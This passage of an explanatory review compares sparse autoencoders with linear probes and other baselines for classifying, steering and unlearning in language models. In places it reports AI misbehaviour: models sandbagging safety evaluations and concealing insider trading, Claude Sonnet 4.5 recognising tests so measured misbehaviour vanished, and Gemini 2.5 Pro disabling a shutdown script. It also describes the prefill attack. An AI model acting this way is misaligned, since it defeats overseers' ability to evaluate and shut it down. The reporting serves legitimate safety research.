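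The researchers also tested whether SAE probes generalised badly because they relied on irrelevant latents. For three tasks, they asked OpenAI's o1 model to rank eight latents by relevance, then removed the lowest-ranked ones. On two of the tasks, this raised the out-of-distribution score by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the score had fallen when the data changed. The larger problem was that relevant latents, such as the one for living rooms, didn't generalise to new data.

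The team also tested whether newer SAEs did better by comparing eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs tended to score slightly higher, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Designers had improved reconstruction over those 14 months, but this had brought little or no benefit for probing.

SAEs did have an advantage on examples that appeared to be mislabelled. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, about a quarter of the labels disagreed with the majority vote of three language models. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that responded to ungrammatical text and classified those sentences more accurately than logistic regression did. A dense probe can learn the mistakes in its training labels, while a classifier that uses only one latent has little capacity to do so. But across all the sentences with corrected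 labels, the two were about equally accurate, so the latent must have done worse on sentences whose original labels were right.

### Reading every token

Anthropic got a result more favourable to SAEs a few months earlier. In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues studied how to detect biology-related misuse in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They asked readers to treat the work like preliminary experiments a colleague might describe at a lab meeting. According to the later studies, SAE probes did slightly better than linear probes on this task.

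Anthropic's probes used each latent's highest activation on any token in a text, a step called max-pooling, rather than only its activation on the last token. This helps when the evidence is spread across a text or appears only in the middle. Anthropic max-pooled the baseline too, taking the highest value of each number in the activation vector, but this puts the baseline at a disadvantage.

Max-pooling works for latents because a high activation means something by itself, which is usually not true of a single number in an activation vector. Suppose, for example, that activation vectors have two numbers, and a probe detects a concept by subtracting the second from the first. The probe outputs 3 for the token (3, 0), which is strong evidence for the concept, and −3 for the token (0, 3). Max-pooling the two tokens produces (3, 3), for which the probe outputs 0, so the evidence is lost. A latent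 for the concept would have activations of 3 and 0, and its maximum would still be 3.

Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger baseline that learns which tokens to read. If token t has the activation vector hₜ, the probe computes

score = Σₜ aₜ(v·hₜ), with aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·hₛ)

The vector v acts as an ordinary linear probe. The vector q determines each token's weight aₜ, and the weights add up to 1. This is a simplified form of the attention mechanism that transformers use to combine information from different tokens.

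The team compared SAE probes with the baselines on 60 randomly selected datasets. SAE probes won on 2.2 per cent of the datasets when both sides read only the last token. Their win rate rose to 19.6 per cent when they used max-pooling and the baselines still read only the last token. It fell to 8.7 per cent when the baselines included the attention probe and each side could use either of its two versions. These percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the team may have had complete results for only 46 of the 60 datasets. The counts are small, but they show how much the apparent success of SAEs depended on the baseline.

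Anthropic's result may still be right. The biology task might be one of the few on which SAEs do win, but Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't check this because they didn't have the data. Smith and colleagues found that max-pooling helped only a little with harmful requests. They suspected that Gemma had already gathered the relevant information at the token that marks the end of the user's turn, since a probe that read only that token did about as well.

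The comparison most favourable to SAEs after DeepMind's announcement was *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, by Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI. They trained an SAE with about half a million latents on GPT-4o and tested it on harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Max-pooled SAE probes generally did better than linear probes on the last token. Sentiment was an exception when there was little training data, apparently because the last token already held most of the information and pooling mostly added noise.

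Tillman and Mossing recommended SAE probes for cases where a monitor has to run with little compute but there is enough compute to train the SAE beforehand. However, they didn't include an attention probe, the baseline that had removed most of the SAEs' advantage in the earlier study. They also found an alternative that needs no SAE, which is to end the text with a question, such as whether the passage contains violence. The model then gathers the relevant information in its last token, where a linear probe can read it. This method worked about as well as SAE probes when training data were plentiful and better when data were scarce, but the monitored model has to process the text an extra time.

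The SAE probes also generalised worse than last-token linear probes in two of the four out-of-distribution tests. The problem arose when the training texts were in English and the test texts weren't, as it had with the latent for living rooms. The paper doesn't formally compare its methods with a separately trained moderation model, but the researchers mention that a much smaller one had matched or slightly beaten their best methods on the moderation tasks.

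### Deception, proteins and artificial data

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an Apollo Research study that tested probes on deception, which matters more to AI safety than grammar or film reviews. Apollo trained several kinds of probes on Llama 3.3 70B. The tests included a model that conceals insider trading and one that deliberately underperforms on safety evaluations (sandbagging). Logistic regression beat the other methods, including SAE probes, at telling deceptive responses from unrelated conversations. For telling deceptive responses from honest ones, performance was relatively similar across methods.

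Three studies repeated the comparison between SAEs and linear probes in other settings. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) examined Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial activation vectors with known features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) included eight text-classification datasets and averaged the results.

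| Study and target | Measure | Linear probe | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltz-1 study: helices in proteins | F1 | 0.85 | 0.73 (best latent) |
| Boltz-1 study: strands in proteins | F1 | 0.82 | 0.51 (best latent) |
| *SynthSAEBench*: known features | F1 | 0.974 | about 0.88 (best design) |
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues: Gemma 2 2B | Accuracy | 95.62% | 94.63% (many latents) |
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues: Pythia 70M | Accuracy | 92.21% | 92.21% (many latents) |

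The size of the gap depends largely on how many latents the classifier can use. In the Boltz-1 study, a probe trained on all the latents recovered about 97 per cent of the linear probe's F1 score in the main part of the network, but only about 82 per cent in the part that generates the final structure. The SAE kept most of the information about helices and strands but spread it over many latents. A classifier can recover that information by combining them, but no single latent represents "strand" nearly as well.

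*SynthSAEBench* uses artificial data in which every target is a true feature by construction. This rules out one explanation that is possible in a language model, where an SAE may lack a latent for harmful intent because the model has no such feature. The linear probes had the advantage of labels for each of the 4,096 most common features, but a perfect SAE would have had latents for those features too. *SynthSAEBench* concludes that the gap between the probes and the SAEs reflects a limitation of current SAE designs.

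### Would a perfect SAE have won?

After DeepMind published its results, Marks argued on X that sparse probing doesn't test whether SAEs do what people had hoped. He thought that even if an SAE broke every activation vector into concepts people can understand, with nothing missing, a sparse probe on its latents might not generalise much better than a dense probe. He took DeepMind to be testing whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. That hypothesis could be false however good the SAE is, and he considered the arguments for it fairly weak to begin with.

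Marks therefore thought the result should lower people's expectations of interpretability in general more than their expectations of SAEs. He didn't count the linear probe as a rival interpretability method because, although it worked as a classifier, nobody had used its direction to understand anything.

Nanda replied that probing was only one of the reasons he had changed his mind about SAEs. Other practical tests had also gone badly, researchers kept finding flaws such as absorption, and the few successes seemed narrow. He still thought the probing result counted. He would have been satisfied if SAEs had done slightly worse than linear probes, but the size of the gap suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Either harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts, or the SAEs hadn't learned it. In both cases, people still need to detect harmful intent, and the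 linear probe could do it.

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind partly agreed with Marks. They were no longer sure that an ideal SAE would do better than a dense probe when the data change.

Experiments with known features can test this directly, and the answer depends on how the data change. Barin-Pacela and colleagues studied familiar features in new combinations. A simplified version has three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. Their strengths, x₁, x₂ and x₃, are between 0 and 1. In the training data, feature 2 always appears with either feature 1 or feature 3. The probe must detect whether x₁ is above 0.5.

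To classify every training example correctly, the probe has to ignore feature 2, so its weights must be perpendicular to direction 2. With weights of length 1, its reading is then

0.87(x₁ − x₃)

The probe makes no mistakes on the training data because features 1 and 3 never appear together there. If they appear together in the test data, the probe detects feature 1 only when x₁ exceeds x₃ by more than 0.5. When both strengths are random and evenly spread between 0 and 1, it misses three quarters of the cases it should catch.

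Someone who knew the three directions, and that at most two features are active at once, could still recover the strengths exactly. An arrow between directions 1 and 3 can come only from those two features. But recovering the strength of feature 1 takes more than one weighted sum, because the right weights depend on which other feature is active. An ordinary SAE encoder can't recover the strengths exactly either, since each latent is a single weighted sum followed by ReLU.

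The same difficulty could arise in large models. For a million features with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that recovering the features takes about 920 dimensions with a method that searches for sparse combinations, and about 20,000 with linear readout. A layer with 4,096 dimensions would be large enough for the sparse method but too small for linear readout.

The experiments used between 50 and 10,000 artificial features. An algorithm that knew the true directions and searched for the best sparse combination for each vector classified about 97 per cent of the out-of-distribution examples correctly, regardless of the number of features. A version that had to learn the directions scored 0.92 with up to 500 features, compared with 0.83 for the linear probe, but did worse than the probe with more features. SAEs offered no consistent advantage at any number of features.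 Replacing the SAE's encoder with the search algorithm barely helped, because the SAE had learned the wrong directions.

So a perfect set of directions can produce a large advantage on out-of-distribution data. But these researchers chose a kind of change that linear probes handle badly. In DeepMind's experiment the linear probe generalised almost perfectly, so even a perfect SAE could have gained almost nothing. Marks was right that failing to beat the probe in that experiment is weak evidence about an SAE's quality. But Nanda's point was that the SAEs did clearly worse than the probe, and Marks's argument doesn't explain that.

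### Explaining the shortfall

Smith and colleagues offered several explanations and guessed that a mixture of them was correct. One was that harmful intent can't be expressed as a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case a sparse probe would fail even with a perfect SAE. This may explain why single latents did badly, but it can't explain why dense probes on the reconstructions also did worse on OOD data, because those probes could use everything the SAE had kept.

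The drop in performance on reconstructions better fits another of their explanations, that the SAE's dictionary lacked some directions that matter for harmful intent. This result also holds up best against Marks's objection. A perfect SAE would reconstruct each vector exactly, so a dense probe on the reconstructions would do as well as one on the originals. The drop of 0.039 to 0.048 is therefore due to a shortcoming of these SAEs, whatever one thinks of sparse probing.

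The researchers also suggested that the SAEs might have learned the relevant concepts, but not cleanly. The other study's latent that recognised living rooms only in English is an example. Finally, they suggested that because an SAE has latents for spurious patterns as well as relevant concepts, a sparse probe won't necessarily select the relevant ones. Removing irrelevant latents helped only modestly in tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, and DeepMind had already removed some spurious patterns from its data, so this explanation probably accounts for only a small part of the gap.

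A reader of DeepMind's post suggested that the model's concept of harmfulness may differ slightly from that of the people who labelled the data. A linear probe trained on the labels would learn the labellers' concept. An SAE that had found the model's own concept would score lower, even though its latent would better predict what the model will do. The reader proposed testing whether SAEs can predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request. DeepMind's experiment can't rule this out, but the explanation doesn't apply to *SynthSAEBench*, where the labels follow the true features exactly and the SAEs still fell short.

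The case for linear probes is therefore strongest when someone has labelled examples and wants a classifier. In comparisons across several models and many kinds of tasks, SAEs have rarely outperformed strong baselines. These comparisons didn't test whether SAEs can reveal something that nobody had thought to label, which is the use that DeepMind's researchers still considered promising.

Marks also proposed a fairer test of interpretability. A person would read the latents' descriptions and decide which ones the classifier may use, instead of letting an algorithm pick a few. Kantamneni and colleagues did a small version of this when they tried to remove irrelevant latents, with a language model in place of the person.

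*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) had more success with a related method that didn't use an SAE. It took a deception probe trained on role-play examples from Llama 3.1 8B and limited it to directions selected for their interpretability. The directions came from principal component analysis, a much older method that finds the main ways in which a set of vectors varies and needs much less compute than an SAE. The AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on a test about reports of insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. The low starting scores show that dense probes don't always generalise as well as DeepMind's did, and the gains suggest that human-readable directions can help when they don't.

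## Did they do better at steering models or removing knowledge and bias?

Researchers wanted to use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to change models as well as to read concepts from their activation vectors. Adding or subtracting a latent's direction does change what a model does next, as Golden Gate Claude showed for a single latent. But in language models, editing latents mostly hasn't worked better than methods that need less compute, whether the goal was to steer a model, remove dangerous knowledge from it or stop it from relying on an irrelevant cue. The evidence is more mixed than it is for probing, though.

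### Steering towards a concept

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison, *AxBench*, which tested about a dozen methods on two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from the descriptions that language models had written for the latents of Google DeepMind's SAEs. Every concept therefore had a latent that supposedly represented it, which should have helped the SAEs.

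To steer with an SAE, the researchers added the latent's direction w to the activation vector h, at a strength α:

h′ = h + αw

The closest rival, difference-in-means, uses the same formula with a different w, which is the average activation vector of texts that contain the concept minus the average of texts that don't. Each concept had 144 texts, which cost less than a cent in total. GPT-4o-mini wrote the half that contained the concept, and the Gemma model under test wrote the rest. Wu and colleagues also tried prompting, in which a language model writes an instruction to bring up the concept. They tried LoRA too, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Their own method, ReFT-r1, learns one direction from labelled examples and trains it jointly for detection and steering.

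The steered model then answered ordinary instructions, such as a request for a poem. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (C), how well it followed the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

and is zero if any of the three is zero. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 strengths, picked the best one on five instructions and reported its score on five others.

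The table shows averages over the four layers. The last column is the AUROC for a separate task, detecting the concept in a text.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
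| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The lowest score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at least 83 per cent of the SAE-steered answers scored zero. Those answers left out the concept, ignored the instruction or were incoherent. Steering more strongly didn't solve this, because it made every method worse at following instructions.

Prompting is a hard baseline to beat, since developers train these models to follow prompts. Difference-in-means is a fairer comparison because, like SAE steering, it adds a single direction. It beat the SAEs on only about 60 per cent of concepts, counting ties as half, so its advantage is real but modest. Linear probes, which beat SAEs at classification, steered even worse than SAEs. Evidently, the direction that best separates two sets of texts may not be one that makes the model write about the difference.

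The two SAE rows show a problem with the descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used their labelled examples to choose the latent, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, so the latent whose description matched the concept was often not the best one for detecting it. Steering didn't improve. Even so, they acknowledged that the poor results were partly due to the automatic descriptions, which tend to name particular words and miss more abstract concepts. They also cited a 2024 experiment in which SAEs did well at stopping a model from using regular expressions (compact search patterns) in its code.

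### Better labels for the latents

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, responded to *AxBench* by labelling latents differently. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own questions. A latent got the label "baseball" if it was active on enough of the tokens in posts with that tag and seldom active in other posts. They dropped tags with too few posts, kept only latents that raised the probability of related words when amplified, and then took the 50 best matches between latents and tags.

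They repeated this for eleven forums, on subjects from cooking to law, at layers 17 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B. On several forums, the average steering score came close to the LoRA score in *AxBench*, which is about 0.6 for this model and three to four times what SAEs had scored there. Prompting still scored higher, and the method did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

A control experiment by Jørgensen and Hansen suggests that the difference comes from the choice of latents. When they steered with 100 random latents and the standard descriptions, the scores were about as low as in *AxBench*. Latents selected by their method did better than random ones even with the standard descriptions, so the method finds latents that are good for steering as well as producing better labels. Their paper suggests that *AxBench* had held SAEs back by using one steering strength for all latents, but this can't account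 for the difference, because Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for every concept.

The LoRA score isn't directly comparable because it comes from *AxBench*, which used different concepts and layers. Jørgensen and Hansen didn't train LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on the old descriptions, which suggests that simple topics like baseball are easier to get a model to talk about, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too. *AxBench* also averaged over sampled concepts, whereas the new study kept only the best matches. The study therefore shows that some latents steer well, but someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may not find a latent for it.

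The new method also needs labelled texts, and not needing them was what had set SAEs apart. Anyone who has posts tagged "baseball" can calculate a difference-in-means direction from them in moments. The study didn't test that baseline on the tags, so the claim in its title that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines" goes further than its evidence.

The paper's examples also show what a good score means. When steered towards dinosaurs, the model suggested "Dino Academy" and "Jurassic Jigs" as names for a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school. When steered towards alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French, it answered "Bonsoir" and then advised drinking responsibly. Both answers scored 1.5 out of 2. Jørgensen and Hansen describe this kind of steering as controlled damage and don't expect it to be very useful in products. They value it more as a check on labels, because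 if amplifying a latent makes the model talk about dinosaurs, the label "dinosaur" is probably not just a coincidence in the dataset.

### Removing knowledge

Unlearning means removing certain knowledge from a trained model, such as knowledge about biological weapons, without harming its other abilities. The usual methods fine-tune the model, and it is hard to tell whether they erase the knowledge or hide it. SAEs seemed to offer a more transparent alternative, in which researchers would find the latents for the dangerous subject and switch them off.

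Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Gemma 2B and the newer Gemma 2 2B. They started with 1,273 multiple-choice questions on the subject. Gemma 2B answered 44 per cent correctly, but a model can get a quarter right by guessing among four options. To filter out lucky guesses, they kept only the 172 questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options.

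One latent in Gemma 2B responded to text about natural selection and adaptation. The researchers tested it on a multiple-choice question about antibiotic resistance in bats, which the model answered correctly (A) with a probability above 0.99. Setting the latent to zero changed nothing. They then set it to a negative value wherever it would have been active, which pushes the activation vector in the opposite direction. At about −20, the model chose the wrong answer, C, with equal confidence. Its answers to unrelated questions didn't get worse until the value went below −30. The edit worked for 19 of the 24 orderings of the answer options.

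The failure at zero matters because the original idea was to remove knowledge by setting its latent to zero. If the latent had contained the knowledge, that should have been enough. The information needed to answer apparently remained in other latents, or in the part of the vector that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. Setting the latent to a large negative value can still change the answer by overwhelming what remains.

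Farrell and colleagues tested how much the latents' own directions mattered. They still intervened when the biology latents fired, but pushed the activation vector in random directions instead. On Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less knowledge and did more damage. On Gemma 2B, random directions worked just as well as the latents' own. In that model, the SAE seems to have mainly detected when to disrupt the activations, and a linear probe might have done that too.

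In the main comparison, Farrell and colleagues edited 10 to 50 latents of Gemma 2 2B at once and compared the results with RMU, an established fine-tuning method. The two methods could remove similar amounts of knowledge. The SAE edits did more harm to answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography, but less to the model's predictions on ordinary web text. RMU also had odd effects, and Gemma 2B answered "A" to 62 per cent of the questions after it was applied. Still, the researchers concluded that SAEs or the ways of editing them would have to improve a great deal to compete. The SAE edits also left the weights unchanged, so anyone who could turn the edits off could recover the knowledge.

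SAEs have done better in diffusion models. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of a text-to-image model and blocked the latents for unwanted content. They reported the best results to date on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark for removing styles and objects, and said the method withstood adversarial attacks and could remove several concepts in turn. It slows image generation by about 10 per cent and is less accurate on concepts the SAE never saw in training. *SAEmnesia* (2025), which proposes a rival method, acknowledges that *SAeUron* had the best results but notes that *SAeUron* may spread a single concept over several latents.

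The difference between the two tasks may explain the contrast. A style or an object is visible in the picture, so blocking it is close to steering the output. A model that has unlearned biology must fail questions that draw on many related facts, while still answering questions on everything else. The image result is evidence that SAEs can be competitive editing tools, but it gives less reason to expect that they can remove dangerous knowledge from language models, which was the use that mattered most for safety.

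### Removing a gender cue

SHIFT, which Marks, Rager and others introduced in 2024, uses SAEs to correct a classifier that has learned to rely on the wrong information. Suppose a classifier is trained to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies, and in the training data every professor is a man and every nurse a woman. Profession and gender predict the labels equally well, so the classifier may use both. As a simple example, let its score be p + g, where p is +1 for a professor and −1 for a nurse, and g is +1 for a man and −1 for a woman. It gets every training example right, but a male nurse scores −1 + 1 = 0, which favors neither profession.

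With SHIFT, researchers find the latents that most influence the classifier. A person looks at what each one responds to and deletes the ones they judge irrelevant to the profession. In the illustration, this removes g, so the male nurse gets the correct score of −1. Unlike ordinary retraining, SHIFT doesn't require biographies of male nurses or female professors.

This was one of the few early demonstrations of SAEs on a practical problem, and it used the latents' descriptions for something that a standard probe can't do. But deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work nearly as well. SHIFT requires someone to recognise gender as the irrelevant cue, and anyone who does can also search the text for "she" and "his". SHIFT could still be useful if the latents revealed a cue that nobody had suspected or that doesn't depend on particular words, but the gender task is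 too easy to show whether it helps in either case.

### Did better scores bring better performance?

Researchers had mostly judged new SAE designs by their reconstruction error. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether that was a good guide. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and scored them on eight measures, including unlearning and an automatic version of SHIFT. The SHIFT measure deletes a fixed number of latents, usually 20, and records how far a biased classifier recovers.

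One of their measures of reconstruction is the "loss recovered". They replace a layer's activation vectors with the SAE's reconstructions and see how much worse the model predicts text:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is the loss when the SAE's reconstructions replace the model's vectors, and H₀ is the loss when those vectors are set to zero. If these were 2, 2.4 and 10, the SAE would have recovered 95 per cent of the loss.

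An SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly with only one active latent per token and still explain nothing. With unlimited latents, it could do this by giving each activation vector a latent of its own. The SAEs in the study weren't that extreme, but reconstruction was still an unreliable guide to how well they did on other measures. With fewer than 100 active latents, Matryoshka SAEs came fifth of the seven designs on reconstruction. Yet in the usual range of sparsity they did best on five of the eight measures, including absorption and the SHIFT test. The oldest design, with a plain ReLU, reconstructed worst but had the best single latents for probing when many latents were active.

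As the dictionaries grew, reconstruction and automatic interpretability scores improved, but absorption got worse. For most designs, deleting the same number of latents also removed less of the unwanted cue, and this decline persisted when the researchers deleted more latents. They suspect that larger dictionaries split a concept into so many narrow latents that a few no longer cover it. Matryoshka SAEs, which have to keep some general latents, mostly avoided this.

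These results come mainly from Gemma 2 2B. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage on the SHIFT test, perhaps because that model represents professions and gender less well. Karvonen and colleagues also note that simpler baselines beat SAEs on several of their tasks, so doing better than other SAEs doesn't show that a method is useful.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether SAEs with higher interpretability scores are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs across three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity, and gave each an automatic interpretability score and an *AxBench* steering score. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's coefficient, which is, ties aside, the share of SAE pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. A value of 1 means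 identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

The coefficient was 0.298, which means that the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The link was strongest, at 0.54, for SAEs with about 50 active latents per token, and it disappeared for those with 500 or more.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the latents that steer best. They amplified one latent at a time and measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next token changed. Using only latents that caused large changes more than doubled the steering scores, from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen 2.5 3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma 2 9B. These scores are on average about 30 per cent higher than those from the best earlier selection method. The paper reports this improvement as 52.52 per cent, which is the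 difference between the two methods' percentage gains over the unselected SAEs. Part of the gain may be luck, since the researchers tried several groups of latents and kept the best for each SAE.

Among these selected latents, the coefficient fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This makes sense because the interpretability score depends on which texts activate a latent, while the steering score depends on how the latent's direction affects the rest of the model. A latent can respond to an obvious topic but have little effect on the output, or strongly affect the output without responding to anything easy to describe.

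So if the goal was to control models, the effort spent on reconstruction and interpretability scores was poorly aimed. The scores had some value, since an SAE that reconstructs badly loses information, and more interpretable SAEs steered slightly better on average. But gains on them were weak evidence of progress, and with larger dictionaries they could hide a decline. Matryoshka SAEs suggest that designers could do better by targeting a known fault, such as absorption, although the same design came furthest from the true directions when Korznikov and colleagues tested it on artificial data. Practical tests would have exposed the problems earlier, but it is much less clear that they would have led to SAEs that beat the baselines. Choosing latents specifically for steering still left Gemma 2 9B at 0.289, while difference-in-means had scored 0.322 at the same layer in *AxBench*, on different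 concepts and with no selection.

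## What did Google DeepMind decide, and what did other laboratories do?

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues wrote that Google DeepMind's interpretability team was deprioritising basic research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) "for the moment" but would keep SAEs as one of its tools. They didn't think SAEs were useless or that everyone should stop working on them. In their summary they speculated that the rest of the field was over-invested in SAEs, and further down they wrote "somewhat over invested". They didn't estimate how much effort the field was spending on SAEs or how much would have been reasonable.

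### Why the team changed course

The probing results were disheartening, but Smith and colleagues said they wouldn't have changed course because of those alone. They also considered other groups' failures in probing, unlearning and steering, and defects such as absorption. The successes that included a clear comparison with baselines were mostly on narrow problems, such as the one with regular expressions, a simple concept that an SAE probably captures easily. The team saw more promise in image models, in audits and in generating hypotheses about text datasets. But they argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks on which they beat the baselines.

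They admitted this kind of evidence is hard to weigh. One success may be a lucky choice of task, and one failure may come from a task that doesn't suit SAEs. Even several successes might not justify the resources needed to train SAEs and develop the method. Nanda said members of the team disagreed about how much the probing result should count. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the post, had lowered his expectations of interpretability as a whole and was mostly doing other work.

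Smith and colleagues thought the community's large investment in SAEs had made most sense when it seemed that SAEs might transform the rest of interpretability. That now looked less likely, so the investment looked too large. This argument applies best to people who had been counting on a transformation, and less to someone like Marks, who had always treated SAEs as a rough clustering method.

The team was equally doubtful that transcoders and other relatives of the SAE would change the field soon. It advised people still working on SAEs to spend less time improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more time finding out what limits SAEs on practical tasks. It also wanted cheaper ways to train acceptable SAEs. The team said it might return to the subject if it found an important and tractable direction, or if others made significant progress on the main defects.

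For its own work, the team named three directions:

- model diffing, which compares two versions of a model to find out what changed between them;
- model organisms of deception, which are models that researchers deliberately train to deceive so that they can study them;
- thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

In July 2025, Nanda told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes". He called them a simple, boring technique that works, and he wanted a portfolio of different methods. By then he no longer hoped that interpretability would reverse-engineer models completely.

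### The pragmatic vision

At the start of December 2025, Nanda's team turned this change of mind into a general research strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team said researchers should pick a problem that matters for making advanced AI go well, which it called a North Star, and then find a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress on that problem. They should try the simplest methods first and develop complicated ones only when those fail. Nanda presented the strategy the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

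SAEs were the team's main example of what goes wrong without proxy tasks. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, hoping for an interpretable description of any activation vector. Looking back, it thought it had made "significant tactical errors" and had learned little in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether this hope was realistic. At the end of those six months, in April 2024, the team named scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals. So by its own later account, it committed to SAEs before it had much evidence on the most important question, whether they could provide such a description.

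The scores were hard to interpret. A perfect reconstruction would have been a great result, but nobody could say what a slightly smaller error would allow researchers to do. The team had also begun to doubt that the error would ever disappear. Larger SAEs kept recovering new concepts from the part of the vector that smaller ones had failed to reconstruct, which suggested that this part wasn't just noise from superposition. The team felt it had learned far more from testing specific predictions, such as whether sparse probes generalise better, even though the results were mostly negative.

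In March, the team speculated that the field was somewhat over-invested in SAEs. In December, it wrote more firmly that it had deprioritised them because they didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's level of investment, though it still had no measure of that investment. It also called SAEs a powerful tool for discovering unexpected things in a model, and recommended building a dataset instead when researchers already know what they want to study.

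The strategy's leading example came from Anthropic. In pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero because the model had become good at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted from the model's activations a direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Nanda's team said that in 2024 it would have expected SAEs to make this kind of steering easier.

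This is only one case, and the team said its views didn't depend on it. The direction might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour and so caused the misbehaviour it seemed to uncover. The team mentioned this possibility but didn't believe it had happened. Even so, the example is awkward for supporters of SAEs, who had hoped SAEs would find cleaner directions for abstract concepts, because two prompts were enough to produce this direction.

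The team's own investigation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did not even require looking at the model's activations. The model sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutting down took priority, it always complied.

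### Objections to the new strategy

Most of the discussion under the post was about how science makes progress. One critic argued that researchers who choose projects for their expected impact within ten years will miss the most important discoveries. Newton, for example, could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world. The critic also worried that work on problems such as test awareness would shift from fixing models to producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

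Rohin Shah, who co-wrote DeepMind's March post, replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental work. He thought such work could determine whether an AI catastrophe happens. The critic had claimed only that one can't rely on incremental work, not that it never helps, and counted mechanistic interpretability among the few parts of AI safety that seemed "robustly good". David Bau, an interpretability researcher who had commented on a draft, published a separate reply called *In Defense of Curiosity*.

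The critic's argument supports basic research on how networks represent things, but it is a weaker defence of what many SAE researchers were doing in 2024, because designing one SAE after another to improve a reconstruction score is also work towards a narrow target. The team accepted that some of the field should follow its curiosity, though its members disagreed about how much. It also said it was "pretty hard to tell" whether ambitious reverse-engineering was overcrowded.

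Another commenter questioned whether tests on current models are good proxies for tests on future ones. Their example was the prefill attack, in which a researcher writes the first words of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. This works well on today's models, but a more capable model might recognise the trick. The commenter suggested teaching current models about such attacks and then comparing methods on those models. One of the post's authors agreed that this could test a specific worry about future models, but preferred problems that arise in real models when available. The same doubt applies to the comparisons with SAEs, because a simple method that beats them on a current model might not do so on a later one.

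A third commenter had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of safety problems because they doubted it. They thanked Nanda for changing course in public but called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". They blamed a culture of genius worship, with Chris Olah as the example, and were surprised by how many readers disagreed. The comment fits the idea that Anthropic's reputation helped draw researchers to SAEs, but it is one long-standing sceptic's opinion and contains no new evidence for that idea.

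### Gemma Scope 2

Less than three weeks after publishing its new strategy, the team released another large collection of SAEs. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters to produce it. The collection covers five sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model, each in a base and a chat version. For every layer of these ten models, it includes transcoders and twelve SAEs, one for each combination of three places in the layer, two dictionary sizes and two levels of sparsity.

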